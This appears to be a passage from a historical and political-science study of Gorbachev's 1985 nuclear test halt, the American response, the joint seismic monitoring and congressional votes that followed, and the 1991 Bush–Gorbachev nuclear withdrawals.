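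The earlier halt was in some ways the opposite, because at least some people in the White House had been willing to take Moscow at its word. James Hagerty, Dwight Eisenhower's press secretary, suggested in *Informal Memorandum From Hagerty to Eisenhower* that the president accept a Soviet announcement of a test halt "at its face value" and try seriously to work out an agreement. Eisenhower had also seen the propaganda value of a moratorium. In a May 1954 meeting, he said that accepting one could put the Russians "on the spot", according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records. American officials who suspected Gorbachev of seeking publicity were therefore attributing to him a motive that Eisenhower had once had.

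The memory of 1961 also made the new halt less reassuring. Khrushchev had refrained from testing for about three years before resuming. Six months into Gorbachev's halt, or even 19, anyone who feared a repetition could say that the Soviet Union had kept its word for longer the last time and still gone back to testing. On that view, no extension could have been reassuring before the summer of 1988, when the halt would have lasted about as long as Khrushchev's.

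The administration was also suspicious because a joint halt would have hurt the United States more than the Soviet Union. In October 1981 Reagan had announced plans to revive the B-1 bomber, which Jimmy Carter had cancelled, to deploy the new MX missile and to put nuclear cruise missiles on submarines. In 1985 that work was well under way, while the Soviet programme was slowing down. The political scientist Nicholas Wheeler writes that US officials saw the Soviet proposal as a "cynical attempt to blunt US nuclear plans" (quoted in Bidgood and Revill).

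They had a point about the joint halt Gorbachev asked for, but not about the one he carried out, because American programmes could continue unaffected while the Soviet Union stopped alone. He could hinder them only by persuading or shaming Washington into joining, and Washington had been refusing a joint halt since before he came to power.

Some US officials thought the real target of the test halt was the Strategic Defense Initiative. William Stearman of the National Security Council staff raised this in a memorandum to McFarlane on 10 September 1985. By then Reagan had decided not to trade the programme for Soviet cuts in weapons. Both the June letter and the Soviet paper for the Reykjavik summit suggest that the suspicion was well founded.

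Yet this motive revealed little about Soviet aims, because a leadership that sought superiority would have wanted to slow American missile defences, and so would one that simply feared them. In the signalling model, the motive made both a sincere and an exploitative Soviet Union more likely to halt testing, so the halt was weaker evidence of either.

The administration was less dismissive in private than in public. On 14 August Reagan asked Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to look into "other actions which the U.S. could propose" on nuclear testing. According to the State Department's *July 1985–August 1985*, a list of declassified documents, the request was top secret and an official hand-carried the original to Washington.

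### The invitation to Nevada

Reagan responded publicly by inviting a Soviet team to the US test site in Nevada to measure an American nuclear explosion. The visit was meant to improve verification of the 1974 and 1976 treaties. American officials wanted this before ratifying either treaty because they believed that neither side could yet measure the other's underground tests accurately enough from a distance.

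Reagan had suggested exchanging visits to test sites in a speech to the United Nations in September 1984, and Matlock's memo of 18 July shows that the State Department was already preparing an invitation. But Gorbachev's letter determined when it was sent. On 28 July, after receiving the letter, State Department officials urged issuing the American proposal at once "so we can announce it as a counter to the Soviet ploy" (quoted in Bidgood and Revill). Reagan sent the invitation privately, and the White House spokesman Larry Speakes announced it the next day, shortly before Gorbachev's own announcement became public.

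In August, Reagan's staff drafted a reply for him that politely described the two leaders' letters as having "crossed", although American officials had read Gorbachev's letter before they sent theirs.

Moscow dismissed the invitation just as quickly. TASS called it an attempt to distract from American "reluctance to reach agreement" on limiting and banning tests. Gorbachev had received it about a day before the White House made it public, and Washington had received similar notice of the Soviet halt. The invitation was to measure an explosion, so it also presupposed further tests, which Gorbachev was trying to stop. A year later, in August 1986, he was still complaining to Soviet viewers that the Americans had invited his country to Nevada "to see how it is done".

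But at least some officials behind the offer meant it seriously. The Reagan Library folder also contains a draft letter from Shultz to Eduard Shevardnadze, the new Soviet foreign minister, proposing that technical experts from each side visit the other's test site. If the visits went well, the administration would ask the Senate to ratify the two treaties and would announce talks on a lower limit for underground tests. Shultz's drafters expected Soviet officials to suspect propaganda or an attempt to gather intelligence, and had him assure Shevardnadze that the concern about verification was real.

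The draft letter from Reagan to Gorbachev proposed that each leader name a representative, and that the two representatives meet unofficially and in confidence to look for common ground on testing. Reagan's staff had evidently recognised that the public exchange was making things worse, since they wrote that "public jockeying for propaganda advantage" could only deepen mistrust. Both letters are drafts, so they show what officials were prepared to consider but not what the administration had agreed to offer.

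On 5 December 1985 Moscow made a new proposal that included an offer of inspection, which addressed the objection American officials had raised most often. If verification had been the main obstacle, the offer should have led to at least some movement on a joint halt. But in a directive of 23 December, Reagan concluded that as long as the United States and its allies relied on nuclear weapons to deter attack, "we will have to conduct nuclear tests" (quoted in Bidgood and Revill). The administration would keep seeking better verification for the two older treaties and would repeat the invitation to Nevada.

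The two governments were therefore talking about different things, the Americans about measuring tests more accurately and the Soviets about ending them. Experts from both sides met to discuss testing in the summer of 1986. The Americans considered verification the central issue, and the Soviet spokesman Gennady Gerasimov complained that they were unwilling to discuss "the essence of the matter".

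### A cheap gesture or a missed signal?

The US administration may have been right to discount the halt because the Soviet Union gave up little by stopping its tests, or it may have misread a halt that required a substantial sacrifice.

In August 1985 the first account was the stronger one. Gorbachev was new in office, the announcement followed a familiar pattern, and he had promised to stop testing for only five months. An exploitative Soviet leadership could easily have made the same promise, gained publicity over the autumn while the United States kept testing, then resumed on 1 January 1986 and blamed Reagan.

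The first renewal should therefore have counted as evidence against the theory that Gorbachev was trying to freeze American weapons programmes. The United States had not stopped testing, so he could have ended the halt in January 1986 without breaking a promise. He extended it even though Washington had repeatedly declined to join and the halt was restricting only Soviet tests, not American ones. The renewal in August 1986 should have been stronger evidence, because by then Soviet officials were openly discussing the military disadvantages.

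In the earlier example of a halt with renewals, a fourth renewal would raise the rival's belief that the mover was sincere from 0.77 to about 0.87. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that an exploitative state is half as likely as a sincere one to renew. If it is four-fifths as likely, four renewals raise the rival's belief from 0.3 to only 0.51. If it is just as likely, the belief stays at 0.3 however long the halt lasts.

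American officials seem to have been closer to the last of these. In an August 1986 analysis held at the Reagan Library, U.S. government media analysts reported the signs of pressure on Gorbachev but judged that he had designed his broadcast mainly to appeal to Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States. They thought the Soviet leadership expected the political benefits to outweigh any military risk. When Gorbachev told a Czechoslovak newspaper in September that a power's willingness to ban tests showed how serious it was about disarmament, the analysts again saw an attempt to put public pressure on Washington.

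Gorbachev's critics were probably right that he was appealing to the public over Washington's head, and he hardly hid it. But that didn't make him insincere, since a leader who truly wanted a test ban would also have appealed to the public after his rival refused one. Because publicity gave sincere and insincere leaders alike a reason to renew the halt, Washington could learn less about his intentions from the renewals. Gorbachev might have done better to extend the halt more quietly, or for longer at a time. Each short extension brought a new deadline and a new announcement, which his critics could take as further evidence that he was seeking publicity.

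The political scientists Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman, who studied how the great powers responded to each other's moves, concluded that the halt had improved the Soviet Union's image among "a few Reagan administration officials" as well as among the public and US allies (quoted in Bidgood and Revill). The scholar Alan Collins thinks that Moscow's persistence despite American refusal began to break down Western distrust. Both judgements apply to a wider group than Reagan's inner circle, where there is little sign that any particular renewal changed the prevailing view.

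Soviet commentators disagreed about whether that circle could be persuaded. In a television discussion in August 1986, Valentin Zorin said Reagan's team was united against arms control and only pretended to disagree in order to deceive the public. Bovin and Vitaly Zhurkin, of the Soviet institute that studied the United States, countered on air that there was a real struggle in Washington, and Bovin added that Congress and the allies could influence the president.

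Zhurkin and Bovin were right that the administration was divided, as Shultz's draft letter shows. But the United States would probably not have stopped testing even if it had read the Soviet halt more accurately. In the worked example, the rival gains by joining a sincere mover. Chain's letter of December 1984 and Reagan's directive a year later suggest that the administration did not see the choice this way. It wanted to test new weapons and maintain confidence in existing ones, and would have needed to do so even if it had been certain that Gorbachev was sincere. Reagan talked of joining a permanent ban once the United States had caught up, but his spokesman quickly made clear that this was not a new initiative, NZPA-Reuter reported.

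For this reason, the American refusal is weak evidence that a halt that requires sacrifice cannot persuade a rival's leaders. Even if Gorbachev had convinced everyone in the White House of his good intentions, the United States might still have kept testing. To get a joint halt, he also had to change what the United States wanted from its own tests or make it politically harder for Reagan to continue them.

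## Pressure through scientists and legislators: what the test halt changed later

Reagan needed Congress to fund nuclear testing, and its members could vote against testing without trusting Gorbachev any more than Reagan did. A halt can therefore also work without changing the rival leaders' opinion of the state that halted, because other people in their country can use it to put pressure on them.

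Gorbachev had some reason to expect such help. In June 1982 about a million people gathered in New York's Central Park to call for a freeze in the nuclear arms race. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who worked with several of Gorbachev's scientific advisers, believes the movement changed Soviet thinking. The interview *Citizen Scientist* (von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2019) describes how Soviet leaders had assumed that the armed forces and arms companies ran the United States, and then saw an opposing force that might create an opening for negotiations.

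### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

Officials in the Reagan administration had suggested that the Soviet Union might be cheating on its halt with small tests at its main site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. In October 1985 Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, met von Hippel at a conference in Copenhagen and suggested that outsiders could check. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), Velikhov said Moscow would let a foreign group set up seismometers around the test site. This was a large change from 1962, when talks on banning underground tests failed because John F. Kennedy wanted at least five or six inspections a year on Soviet soil and Khrushchev would accept no more than two or three.

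Velikhov and von Hippel brought three candidates to Moscow in May 1986. An international group of parliamentarians could not take part unless the United States joined the halt, and the administration would not let the US Geological Survey take part. That left the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group. On 28 May it agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three stations around Semipalatinsk and three around the Nevada test site. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) gave the first year's cost as $2.4 million and described the aim as showing that verification was no obstacle to a test ban.

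*A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) reported that the American team opened its first station on 9 July. According to a story von Hippel heard from Velikhov, Politburo hardliners objected so strongly that Gorbachev suggested dropping the project, and Velikhov replied, "Sorry, boss, they're already there."

A Soviet leadership decision, *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986), makes the project look less improvised. It is dated 9 July, the day the first station opened, and supports the agreement on the basis of a late-June memo signed by the defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, among others. The hardliners may well have resisted, but Moscow had formally approved the stations by then.

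Washington was less welcoming. When Soviet seismologists came to help choose sites around the Nevada range in November 1986, the administration would let them visit only if they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of US measuring equipment. Moscow replied that this was the wrong delegation to do so. NRDC said it had received quiet help from inside the executive branch, although Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, criticised the project in public. The Soviet scientists reached Nevada two years after the Americans went to Kazakhstan.

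### Telling a test from an earthquake

An underground explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, while in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other. Both produce fast compression waves, which reach a seismometer first, and slower waves that shake the ground from side to side. An explosion puts relatively more of its energy into the compression waves, and the first movement at every station is a push, whereas an earthquake pushes towards some stations and pulls away from others. Depth also helps distinguish them, because many earthquakes start much deeper than anyone can drill.

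Opponents of a test ban worried that the Soviet Union would wait for an earthquake and hide a test beneath it. In July 1986 von Hippel showed Gorbachev a record from a Norwegian array of seismometers in which an explosion could be detected despite an earthquake. The magnitude-5.8 earthquake struck near the Aleutian Islands on 14 September 1979. The explosion, at Semipalatinsk, 4,000 kilometres from the array, was half a kiloton (equal to 500 tons of TNT), about a thirtieth of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Only the earthquake appears in the signal between 1.2 and 3.2 hertz (cycles per second), but between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz it is much weaker and the explosion stands out (von Hippel 2013).

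Von Hippel called the 1979 explosion chemical in that article, but *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) calls it a nuclear test. The disagreement points to a limitation of the method. It works for both kinds of explosion, but a seismogram can show that an explosion happened without showing whether it was chemical or nuclear.

High-frequency waves fade with distance, so stations close to a test site can detect smaller explosions. According to a grant summary on Grantome, earlier regional records of Soviet tests came from Iran, Afghanistan and India, after the waves had crossed geologically active ground. NRDC expected its permanent instruments, in boreholes about 100 metres deep, to detect explosions of only a few tons.

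This mattered for another way of cheating, which was to muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a huge cavern. Opponents of a ban claimed that the Soviet Union could make the signal 300 times weaker this way, a figure that von Hippel and his co-authors consider exaggerated. Even if it were right, a muffled one-kiloton test would look like an explosion of about three tons, roughly the smallest that NRDC predicted it could detect, though it made that prediction before installing the borehole instruments.

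The first records, from portable instruments on the surface, showed earthquakes and no tests. They did not cover the first eleven months of the halt, before the stations opened. The permanent instruments also came too late to record much of the halt. NRDC planned to install them in January 1987, and the first new Soviet test took place on 26 February, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists.

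It is harder to estimate an explosion's size than to detect it. Seismologists use a formula of this kind:

m = c + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

Here m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons and c depends on the rock. The slope of 0.75 is typical. Some rock carries the waves much better than other rock, so the same bomb can produce different magnitudes at different sites. If analysts set c 0.2 too low, they will overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.2/0.75), about 1.85. They would then mistake a Soviet test at the 150-kiloton limit of the unratified 1974 treaty for one of about 280 kilotons and accuse Moscow of a violation. To reduce this error, the American and Soviet scientists set off chemical explosions near the test sites and measured how well the rock carried the waves.

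### The votes in Congress

The seismologists gave copies of their first records to supporters of a test ban in Congress. Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, held one up in the House of Representatives. On 8 August 1986, a month after the first station opened, the House voted to suspend all but the smallest American tests for a year. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that neither chamber had ever approved a binding test ban before. The House then passed similar measures several times:

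| Date | What the House voted for | Vote | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 August 1986 | No tests above one kiloton for a year, if the Soviet Union also held back and accepted monitoring | 234–155 | House and Senate negotiators dropped it days before the Reykjavik summit |
| 19 May 1987 | No tests above one kiloton while the Soviet Union kept to the same limit | 234–187 | It did not become law |
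| 28 April 1988 | The same limit, with restrictions on where smaller tests could take place | 214–186 | It did not become law |
| 4 June 1992 | No tests for a year, unless a former Soviet republic tested | 237–167 | Congress passed a longer-lasting restriction that autumn |

NRDC claimed much of the credit for the 1986 vote, saying the stations had led important moderates, including Les Aspin, to think Soviet attitudes to verification might be changing. NRDC had an interest in claiming credit, and the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Test Ban* gives another reason for the vote. Both chambers had passed non-binding resolutions urging Reagan to reopen talks on a complete ban, and the House acted once it was clear he would not.

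Many representatives probably wanted a ban whatever happened in Kazakhstan, but the American suspension they voted for would begin only if Moscow accepted on-site verification of the halt it was already observing. Without that halt and some sign that Moscow would let inspectors in, the offer would have looked empty.

These conditions also made it easier for representatives who thought Gorbachev was probably bluffing to vote for the ban. The ban would end if the other side tested, and seismometers would be nearby to detect a test. This limited the possible loss, so matching the halt required less trust, as in the earlier worked example.

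Legislators again used the Soviet halt as an argument in February 1987, when the United States tested despite Moscow's warning that a test would end the halt. House Democrats unanimously condemned the test and called for talks on a reciprocal ban, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Democratic Caucus Condemns U.S. Nuclear Test*.

Support in the House for restricting tests fell after the Soviet Union resumed its own. Supporters won 60 per cent of the votes cast in August 1986, 56 per cent in May 1987 and just under 54 per cent in April 1988, according to Voteview, a database of congressional roll calls. The decline is only weak evidence that the halt had helped, because an election had changed the House's membership in between and the bills differed. Perhaps more surprisingly, a majority still supported restrictions more than a year after Soviet testing had resumed.

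None of these votes stopped a test in the 1980s, though such pressure could affect the administration in other ways. Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the anti-nuclear movement, wrote in the Boston Review that Congress funded only 50 of the 200 MX missiles the administration wanted. McFarlane told him that winning money for weapons required "an arms control policy worthy of the name". Wittner's essay does not deal with the test halt, but something similar may have happened with testing. The order of events suggests a trade, since Reagan asked the Senate to approve the two treaties from the 1970s about three months after the House gave up its 1986 cut-off. His condition was that the treaties would not take effect until the United States could verify them.

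### Six meetings and two old treaties

Soviet and American testing experts met six times in Geneva between July 1986 and July 1987, starting while the Soviet halt was still in force. *It's Encouraging*, a Los Angeles Times editorial from July 1986, noted that Moscow had approved the private seismic stations shortly before the two governments agreed in principle to discuss verification.

Bidgood and Revill recount that in September 1987 the governments agreed to open full negotiations by December and conduct them "stage-by-stage". Experts visited each other's test sites in January 1988. In the Joint Verification Experiment later that year, each government exploded a nuclear device at its own site while specialists from the other side measured the explosion.

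The Americans wanted to use CORRTEX, a method that relies on a cable buried near the bomb. As the shock wave spreads through the rock, it crushes the cable, and the rate at which the cable shortens gives the yield. Seismologists can then compare this yield with the magnitude that distant stations recorded and work out c for that site. The method addressed the American complaint about verifying the old treaties. Both governments ratified the treaties in 1990, and the treaties entered into force that December.

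The treaties were much less than Gorbachev had asked for in 1985, since they capped explosions at 150 kilotons and let both countries keep testing. The Soviet government had also conceded on the order in which issues would be negotiated. In 1986 Gorbachev had complained about being invited to watch an American test, but in 1988 Soviet experts measured one in Nevada.

Bidgood and Revill credit the halt with reviving discussion of limits on testing. The timing of the first expert meetings supports this, but the later steps are harder to attribute to the halt. By the time of the joint experiment, the Soviet Union had been testing again for more than a year, and relations had improved enough for Reagan and Gorbachev to sign a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles.

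### The halts of 1991 and 1992

Gorbachev announced another unilateral halt on 5 October 1991, this time for one year, as part of his reply to Bush's withdrawal of tactical nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union gave up less than it had in the first halt, at least initially, because it had not tested since October 1990. But within a year Congress passed a law to stop American tests too.

The League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Weapons Testing Moratorium* records that the House had voted in June 1992 for a halt that would last only as long as the former Soviet republics did not test. Three senior senators, the Republican Mark Hatfield and the Democrats James Exon and George Mitchell, then attached a longer restriction to a bill funding the country's nuclear programmes. It allowed up to 15 more tests before 30 September 1996 to check the safety or reliability of warheads. After that, the United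 States would have to stop testing if other countries had stopped. The law also required the government to start negotiating a complete test ban.

Bush's administration had resisted such measures, but according to von Hippel, the president decided just before the 1992 election not to veto the funding bill that included the restriction. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban* dates his signature to 2 October, nine days after the last US nuclear test.

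Other countries soon refrained from testing too. The Acronym Institute points out that the American law also stopped British tests, because Britain tested its weapons in Nevada. Russia extended its halt on 13 October, and France said in January 1993 that it would not test as long as Russia and the United States did not. That year Hazel O'Leary, Bill Clinton's energy secretary, concluded that none of the 15 permitted tests was necessary. Negotiators completed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but it has not entered into force because nine states whose ratification it requires, including the United States, have not ratified it.

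Von Hippel presents the 1992 law as the result of pressure that had been building in Congress since the seismologists went to Kazakhstan. There was some continuity with the 1986 House measure, which also made American restraint depend on restraint by other countries. Christopher Paine, a congressional aide who attended that year's Moscow workshop, had worked on the measure with Markey. But the Soviet Union had broken up before the Senate acted, which removed much of the case for new American warheads. Congress might have passed the law in 1992 even if Gorbachev had never stopped testing in 1985. There is a stronger case that the 1991 halt influenced the law, since the House made its own proposal conditional on the former Soviet republics not testing.

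In October 2025 President Donald Trump instructed the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons on an equal basis with other countries, but the US halt on nuclear explosions was still in place in July 2026. That month, von Hippel and his co-authors wrote that every nuclear-armed country except North Korea had complied with the test ban since 1998. They noted that both Trump administrations had accused Russia and China of small tests, but in their view the US government has produced no evidence against Russia, and its seismic evidence against China is ambiguous.

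The 1992 law may no longer do much to prevent American nuclear tests. As von Hippel describes it, Congress required the United States to stop testing only if other countries did, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested since the 1996 deadline. If so, American restraint now depends mainly on a policy that the president can reverse and a treaty that the Senate has not approved.

### How much came from American insistence

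Tong Zhao, in the annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, gives more of the credit to Washington. He argues that the Reagan administration responded to the halt pragmatically, by raising the technical problems that kept it from joining. In his account, joint work on measuring explosions made it possible to ratify the two treaties and prepared the way for the later US halt and the complete ban.

This explains the treaties well. Reagan proposed test-site visits before the halt, and the joint experiment largely followed the American agenda. Even the private stations in Kazakhstan were partly a response to American objections. In Russian Peace and Democracy's *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute* (1997), Velikhov recalled that verification had seemed to be the main obstacle to a complete ban, which led him to explore using an international seismic network.

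Zhao's explanation fits the US halt less well. The joint experiment helped governments measure large explosions, but verifying a complete ban requires detecting small ones, which was closer to what the stations in Kazakhstan could do. In 1990 the United States obtained the verification it wanted for the old treaties, yet it continued testing for almost two more years. If doubts about Soviet compliance had been the main reason for American tests, the administration should then have become more willing to stop, but Congress had to force it to.

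Collins, Goldstein and Freeman attribute a change in Western opinion to the halt. That change is a more plausible explanation for the House votes than for the ratifications, because representatives answered to the American public, unlike the officials who negotiated over yields. Raymond Garthoff, a historian of US–Soviet relations whom Bidgood and Revill also quote, credits Gorbachev's wider effort to resume dialogue, of which the halt was one part.

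The halt most clearly influenced the work of the seismologists and the wording of the 1986 House vote, both within about a year of its start. A government that relies on scientists and legislators to put pressure on its rival may have to wait much longer for the rival to stop. The United States held its last test more than seven years after Gorbachev announced his halt, when he was no longer in office.

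## Cutting first and inviting a match: the nuclear withdrawals of 1991

On the evening of Friday 27 September 1991, George H.W. Bush announced cuts to US nuclear forces on television. By the end of the next day, the United States had no bombers on alert for the first time in more than 30 years. In October, eight days after the speech, Gorbachev replied with a long list of measures that included his one-year test halt. Bush's cuts and the Soviet and Russian responses became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2012) describes how a small group put the first package together in three weeks, based on interviews with the officials involved.

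### Bush's orders and Gorbachev's reply

The largest change was to ground-launched weapons. Bush ordered the destruction of every American nuclear artillery shell and every nuclear warhead for the short-range Lance missile. About 1,700 of these were in Europe and 400 in the United States. He also removed tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines and withdrew those assigned to land-based naval aircraft. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters the next day that the United States would destroy about half of the naval weapons. The rest went into storage, including all the nuclear Tomahawk cruise missiles.

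Bush's cuts did not include the nuclear bombs for aircraft in Europe. NATO decided three weeks later to reduce them, and according to press reports the number would fall from about 1,400 to 700.

President George H. W. Bush took long-range bombers off alert, along with the older Minuteman II missiles that START would eliminate anyway. He cancelled a new short-range missile for bombers and the mobile versions of two land-based missiles.

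Bush was ready to do all this alone. He needed Soviet agreement only for talks on subjects such as warhead safety and missile defence, and for his most ambitious idea, scrapping all land-based missiles with multiple warheads. American experts considered these missiles dangerous because one or two incoming warheads could destroy many warheads at once, so their owner might be tempted to fire first in a crisis.

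The public invitation for Moscow to match the American cuts came late in the planning. The White House, the Joint Staff and the armed services had considered only American cuts, though they hoped for something comparable in return. Civilian officials in the Pentagon added the invitation, mainly because they worried about the security of Soviet warheads.

| Weapons | What Bush ordered | What he asked of Moscow | What Gorbachev announced |
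|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-launched tactical | Destroy all shells and short-range missile warheads | Destroy all, including land mines and air-defence warheads | Destroy all shells, missile warheads and mines; store the air-defence warheads and destroy some |
| Naval tactical | Remove from ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft; destroy about half | The same, with "many" destroyed | The same, with "a portion" destroyed; destroy all if the United States did |
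| Air-delivered tactical | Keep in Europe | Nothing | Put in central storage if the United States did |
| Forces on alert | Stand down bombers and Minuteman II missiles | Keep mobile missiles in garrison; stand down missiles due to go under START | Stand down bombers and 503 missiles; keep rail-mobile missiles in garrison |
| New missiles | Cancel two mobile missiles and a short-range missile for bombers | End work on new multiple-warhead missiles; develop only one single-warhead type | Cancel a small mobile missile and a short-range missile for bombers; stop modernising rail-mobile missiles |
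| Land-based missiles with multiple warheads | Keep for now | Agree to scrap them all on both sides | No direct answer; a proposal to halve long-range forces |

Gorbachev's reply was better than Washington had expected. Reginald Bartholomew, a senior State Department official, landed in Moscow at midday on 5 October to argue for a positive response. The Soviet Foreign Ministry soon gave him a copy of the speech Gorbachev would make that evening. According to the Soviet record in the National Security Archive's *Main Content of the Conversation* (1991), Bartholomew told Alexander Yakovlev three days later that Bush had described the response as very good news.

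Gorbachev offered cuts that Bush had not requested. He promised to reduce long-range warheads to 5,000 instead of the 6,000 that START allowed, to retire three more missile submarines, and to shrink the armed forces by 700,000 people.

Much of what Gorbachev offered on long-range forces changed little. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Analysis of Soviet President Gorbachev's Responses to President Bush's Initiatives* (1991) judged that the steps Moscow had agreed to most quickly would have "minimal impact" on its overall strategic capability. Soviet bombers did not routinely stand on alert anyway. Of the 326 older single-warhead missiles on the list, the Soviets said they had already stood down 126. Crews could launch the mobile missiles from their garrisons as well as from the field. Koch adds that the Soviet Union had already planned to retire the submarines and probably could not have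 afforded to keep 6,000 warheads.

The tactical pledges were much more substantial. In November the CIA calculated that Moscow would destroy almost three-quarters of its tactical warheads if it carried them out, according to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *CIA briefing on Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces*. Gorbachev also pledged to take short-range anti-ship missiles off ships, although Soviet negotiators in the START talks had at first refused to include them even in a non-binding side agreement.

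The second round came in January 1992, a month after the Soviet Union dissolved. Bush stopped production of the B-2 bomber at 20 aircraft, cancelled the small land-based missile, and ended production of the larger Peacekeeper and of new warheads for submarine missiles. Boris Yeltsin answered the next day. He confirmed Gorbachev's pledges on tactical weapons and made the vague ones specific, promising to destroy half of Russia's air-defence warheads and a third of its naval ones. He also promised to destroy half of the air-launched tactical weapons, which Gorbachev had offered only to store, and only if the United States did the same.

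### How much the United States gave up

The US stockpile fell from 21,392 warheads in December 1990 to 10,979 four years later, and Koch knows of no other period in which it shrank so much so quickly. How large a sacrifice this was depends on how much the United States still wanted the weapons.

Dick Cheney and his staff accepted the withdrawal but were mindful of the allies, and the staff wanted to keep a significant share of both the ground-launched and the naval warheads in storage, where the military could get them back. As a compromise, Cheney chose to destroy all the ground-launched warheads but only some of the naval ones. The Pentagon then stressed in public that it could return the nuclear Tomahawks to sea, because it considered them important for protecting allies in Asia.

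The uniformed military had fewer regrets. Many senior naval officers wanted to get rid of all nuclear weapons except submarine-launched ballistic missiles. Some countries did not want nuclear-armed ships in their ports, and commanders thought the weapons were not valuable enough to justify the safety procedures. Powell thought nuclear artillery shells were trouble-prone, expensive to modernise and obsolete because conventional weapons had become so accurate.

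The services had resisted giving up some of these weapons. When Powell proposed eliminating the artillery shells in the spring of 1991, all four service chiefs opposed him, as did Cheney. Early in September, the officers from each service who met to draft the package at first wanted to hold some cuts back as bargaining chips for future talks with Moscow. Powell wanted options that the president could carry out at once, and the officers changed course.

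Allied support for short-range nuclear weapons was also fading. Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, later explained that German unification had made them undesirable because they would now explode on German soil. South Korea was suggesting that the Americans remove the weapons stationed there, and a worldwide withdrawal let them do so without what Scowcroft wanted to avoid, which was North Korea taking a withdrawal from the South alone as the start of a wider American retreat.

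The cancelled programmes were an even smaller loss. Cheney estimated that ending three of them would save $20.2 billion over their lifetimes, but the Senate had already voted that month against funding them. A review of US war plans, completed in April, had also concluded that the country had far more long-range weapons than it needed to deter the Soviet Union.

A suspicious Soviet officer could also have seen the cuts as a way to strengthen American dominance. For most of the Cold War, the United States had kept tactical nuclear weapons in Europe to make up for the larger conventional forces of the Soviet Union and its allies. By September 1991, the Warsaw Pact had dissolved and American conventional forces had just defeated Iraq. Many US commanders now saw tactical nuclear weapons as an obstacle to their own superiority, so a United States that wanted to dominate would have had good reason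 to propose that both sides give them up. In the signalling model, an exploitative United States was almost as likely as a sincere one to make most of these cuts, so they revealed little about its aims.

Bush gave up some negotiating strength by destroying the nuclear artillery shells without first trading them for Soviet concessions. In July 1990 NATO had proposed to eliminate nuclear artillery from Europe as part of an agreement with Moscow, and a government mainly interested in advantage would have waited for that agreement. Bush's decision not to wait was probably the best evidence of good faith in the package, although the shells would have been worth less in a trade each year as the allies lost interest in them.

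### Eight days in Moscow

On the day of the speech, James Collins, the senior American diplomat in Moscow, briefed Gorbachev before Bush telephoned. The two presidents spoke for 28 minutes. Gorbachev was friendly and cautious. He said he could give only "an answer in principle" because there was much to clarify, but that the answer was positive. According to the White House record, which Koch quotes, Bush then asked whether he could tell his audience that he was "inclined to believe" the Soviet response would be positive. Gorbachev thought that would be very good.

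That evening Bush told American viewers that the Soviet response would "clearly be positive". Gorbachev had thus committed himself before his government had studied the details. He could still have offered very little, but a refusal would have embarrassed both presidents.

He then had to persuade the officials who doubted the offer. The group he set up to draft the reply included Defence Minister Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, several generals, diplomats and Yakovlev. Chernyaev spent two days on the text with two colleagues. His diary entry for 6 October, published in translation by the National Security Archive (1991), describes an argument about how much to give up.

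The group came close to scrapping all of the country's long-range bombers. Its members had heard that the Tu-160, the newest, was a "flying coffin" that might reach the American coast but would probably not get home. Bombers made up only 3 per cent of Soviet strategic nuclear forces, by Chernyaev's figures, and each cost 50 million roubles. Shaposhnikov, an airman, objected, and the proposal was removed from the text. Chernyaev's entry records this disagreement about the usefulness of Soviet bombers but no argument over American motives, so by then the doubters had either changed their minds or lost the argument.

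Gorbachev's aides rushed him onto television on 5 October because the foreign minister had just given Bartholomew the answer in writing, and they did not want it to "look like we acted at the Americans' bidding". Their concern explains why he spoke that evening, but not why the answer was ready within eight days.

The more important reason was probably Gorbachev's position at home. Since the August coup, real power had been moving to Yeltsin and the leaders of the other republics. The National Security Archive (2016) argues that Bush's proposals gave Gorbachev an opening, because he still had a standing with foreign leaders that Yeltsin lacked. The CIA's November assessment (copy at the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media) also linked the speed of the reply to Gorbachev's wish to reassert his leadership. His dealings with the republics' leaders were consistent with this. He talked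 to Yeltsin, who broadly agreed. Gorbachev promised to send him a general and a diplomat to explain the details, but Chernyaev thought he then forgot to. He did not inform the other republics' leaders.

Gorbachev was also competing with Yeltsin, whose advisers had drawn up their own disarmament plan. They proposed cutting long-range forces by two-thirds after START, while Gorbachev proposed cutting them by half. If Gorbachev had taken much longer, Yeltsin might have answered Bush first.

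### Why Moscow matched

The timing counts against the simplest explanation for the Soviet response, that Bush's cuts convinced Soviet leaders of his good intentions. Gorbachev agreed in principle by telephone before the United States had moved any warheads, and his officials drafted the reply within a week. They had seen the American bombers come off alert, but most of the package was still a promise. In his speech, Gorbachev treated Bush's initiative as proof that his own "new way of thinking" had won support, and called it a continuation of the Reykjavik summit. If he meant this, it suggests that the cuts confirmed an opinion he already held. Chernyaev's account of the doubters suggests that the cuts did not immediately persuade those who disagreed.

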